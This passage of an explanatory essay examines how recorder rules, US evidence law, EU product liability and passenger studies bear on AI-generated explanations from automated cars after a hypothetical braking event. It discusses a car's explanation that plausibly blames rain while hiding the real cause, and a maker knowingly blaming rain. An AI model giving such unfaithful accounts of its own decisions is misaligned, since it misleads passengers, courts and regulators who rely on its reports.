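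The original version of the example involved no collision. The working group is still discussing whether to record near misses, and in March it wanted the concept clarified first. A car that stops late but without a collision may therefore keep no images.

The EU's own rule for fully automated vehicles requires less. As adopted, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists events such as a collision, a system failure, and the start and end of "emergency operation". For each event, the car must store the position, software version, date, and time to within one second. A car moving at 25 m/s travels 25 m in that second. The list does not include images or the moment when the car first detected an object, so an investigator could not calculate a detection delay from it.

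The car must also store the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". If the invented car's hard braking counted as emergency operation, this entry would be a short official explanation recorded at the time. But the regulation does not define what a reason must contain or how to check it. "Obstacle in lane" might be enough, and a reliable time stamp would not show that this was why the car braked.

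China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024, which took effect in January 2026, requires a recorder for automated driving. US federal rules on crash recorders cover items such as speed and braking, and apply only to recorders that makers choose to fit. California's Vehicle Code requires an automated car to store sensor data from at least the last 30 s before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. Those 30 s would cover more than 600 m of the invented car's approach, including every point at which it could have detected the cones.

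Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves much of the detail to later regulations, but a regulated company commits a crime under the Act if it gives the authorities false or misleading safety information or withholds information they have required. A company that knowingly and falsely blamed rain might therefore face much more serious consequences for telling the regulator than for telling the passenger.

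Even with California's sensor data, an engineer could not replay the drive without the software and other files that the maker holds.

### Expert evidence in US courts

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling an expert witness in a US federal court must show that the testimony will more likely than not help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. An engineer who replayed the invented drive would have to meet this standard, and so would any AI program the engineer relied on. Showing that the program convincingly removes rain from pictures of nearby cars would not be enough, because the case depends on distant ones.

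The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, says that Rule 702 on expert testimony does not clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert, for example through a technician who only pressed the button. The rule against second-hand statements probably doesn't apply either, since its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker. A lawyer might therefore try to present a car's generated explanation without anyone who could defend it.

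In response, the committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply the Rule 702 tests to such output. After mixed public comments, the committee revised the draft in May 2026 but decided not to publish it for another round of comment because it wanted technology experts to examine it first. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium scheduled for October on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

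Judges could still use the revised draft now as a list of questions to ask. The draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. If nobody can, the committee's note advises courts to find in most cases that the output has not been shown to be reliable. The side offering the output could overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate.

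It is hard to know what counts as an error in a driving explanation. If a maker reports that people who watched the video judged 95% of its model's explanations correct, that figure measures how plausible the explanations are. To measure how faithfully they give the real cause of a decision, the maker would need drives in which that cause was known, such as simulated ones where engineers introduced the fault themselves.

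The draft note's criteria also include whether the validation was done in circumstances similar to those of the case, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. Because Alpamayo R1's explanations can change with its random seed, a maker would at least need to have stored the seed to reproduce one.

Some commenters argued that courts should always require an expert. Others thought this too strict, because good test results might be enough. For generated explanations, the stricter view seems better at present, because the experiments on stated reasoning gave different results for different models, and sometimes for two versions of the same model. A judge could not easily apply a published result without an expert's help.

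### Who has to prove the cause

Before an automated car goes on the road, UN rules require its maker to show that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. After an accident, the injured person usually has to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The passenger in the invented example was not hurt and so would probably have no such claim, but might have one if the hard braking had injured their neck.

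The passenger would have only a one-sentence explanation about rain, without the logs held by the maker. Such data can be hard to get, and the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to turn to a hacker for it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) is meant to reduce this imbalance. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Cars sold earlier remain under the 1985 directive, which has no similar disclosure rules. Under the new directive, a claimant with enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. A maker ordered to disclose its detection logs could not provide another explanation instead.

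If the maker fails to disclose what the court has ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The maker can rebut either presumption.

These presumptions could matter a great deal in the invented case. The wet logs are identical whether the planner braked on detection (Case A) or was slow to recognise the closure (Case B), and the passenger could not afford to replay the drive many times to find out which happened. But the passenger may not need to know, because the likely weakness is in the car in both cases. Under the directive, it could be enough to show that the car was probably defective and that its braking caused the injury.

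The maker, however, would have a good reason to run the replay. This could rebut the claim if it showed that a careful driver would have braked just as hard, because a lorry had hidden the cones, whereas a general statement that rain is bad for cameras would not.

### Does rain excuse a late reaction?

The European Commission's regulation gives little support to the idea, sometimes implied by the rain explanation, that responsibility moves from the car to the weather. It defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that include missed detections and conditions such as fog and rain. It lists heavy rain as an example of a critical scenario, and a lower maximum speed as one way for a system to deal with difficult conditions. It also sets minimum standards for avoiding collisions with vehicles that cut in, which apply "independently of environmental conditions",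 but this requirement does not cover cones.

If the system was designed to drive in that amount of rain, the maker should have limited the car's speed to suit its shorter detection range in the wet. If it was not, the system should not have started the trip, or should have stopped somewhere safe when the rain became too heavy. The UN recorder could help show which case applies, because it must log when a car leaves the conditions it was designed for. If there is no such entry, either the rain was within the car's limits or the car failed to detect that it was not.

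The excuse would be stronger if a sudden cloudburst had begun seconds before the cones appeared, but the hypothetical car was driving in steady rain and had time to slow down. A maker could also try the directive's defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but this would be difficult given how much research exists on cameras in rain.

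However, no rule gives a simple figure to check. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft UN text, notes that the text requires a system to detect and respond to relevant objects and events but sets no quantitative performance requirements. A court could not look up how far away a car should detect a cone at 5 mm/h of rain, so it would have to compare the car with something else, such as the maker's own specification or a good human driver. Britain's Act aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, who slow down when they cannot see far enough ahead.

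### How passengers react to wrong explanations

Passengers have no logs or experts, so they have to judge an explanation by how it sounds and what they can see. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested how passengers respond when explanations reveal perception errors. They put 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator for three automated rides of about four minutes each, varying the order between participants. During each ride, the car gave spoken explanations such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane."

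On one ride, the explanations were vague and mentioned only "vehicles", "road users" and "traffic signs". On the other two they were specific, but one of 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 were wrong on the other. An explanation might call a pedestrian a cyclist, or say the car was moving because a traffic light was switched off when the light was green. The researchers added these errors without changing how the car drove. The wrong explanations were therefore also unfaithful, since they misdescribed what the car was correctly responding to.

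After each ride, participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7. They could also press a button during the ride whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. The table gives the averages.

| | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wanted to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

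Frequent errors made participants more anxious than a single error or vague explanations did. They also made participants feel less safe than a single error did. The difference in perceived safety between frequent errors and vague explanations was similar in size but not statistically significant. In written comments, 25 of the 39 participants described the explanations on the ride with frequent errors as implausible, compared with three for the ride with one error.

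Omeiza and colleagues expected vague explanations to make people feel safer by hiding the car's mistakes, but found no evidence of this. The vague ride and the ride with one error scored almost the same. One participant wrote that general words such as "vehicle" made the car seem to understand its surroundings better because the explanation was then correct, although it was only less specific. "Conditions affected the vehicle's response" would have the same advantage over "rain delayed detection", since it would be harder to prove wrong.

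*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulated driving study of how explanation errors affected 232 people. Errors reduced participants' comfort in relying on the car, confidence in it and satisfaction with its explanations. Participants also rated its driving ability lower, even though the driving was identical. The effect was greater when the error was more severe or the situation potentially more harmful.

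Both studies suggest that people notice bad explanations and judge the car more harshly for them. This is only partly reassuring, because passengers could spot the errors in Omeiza and colleagues' study by looking out of the window, for example when they heard "cyclist" but saw a pedestrian. If a stale map caused late braking in the rain, a passenger who heard "rain delayed detection" would see nothing outside to contradict it. The simulator study did not test unfaithful explanations that fitted the scene, which are the most likely to mislead.

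One comment suggests that passengers may still notice how the car drives. After the ride with one error, a participant found the explanations clear and sensible but thought the car sometimes reacted more slowly than they would have.

### From passengers to jurors

Neither study shows how a jury would treat the rain explanation. Participants reported how they felt about a ride they had just taken, and did not have to decide what had caused an event or who should pay for it. Jurors have more time, hear from both sides and may see the logs, so they might be better than passengers at recognising an unsupported explanation. But they might also be worse, because they did not experience the drive and an explanation may seem more authoritative in court.

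If jurors judge driving partly by the quality of the explanation, as Kaufman and colleagues' participants did, they could fault a car that drove well because its explanation was badly worded, or excuse one that drove badly because its explanation was plausible. In the CW-Net research, an explanation changed people's minds about a braking event that it did not account for.

In its note on Rule 707, the committee suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. Researchers could test whether this warning works by giving mock jurors the wet log from Case B, adding the sentence "rain delayed detection" for half of them, and giving the warning to half of each group. If the sentence made jurors less likely to blame the planner and the warning did not reverse this, a warning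 alone would not be enough, and judges would have a stronger reason to exclude such a sentence unless an expert had tested it.
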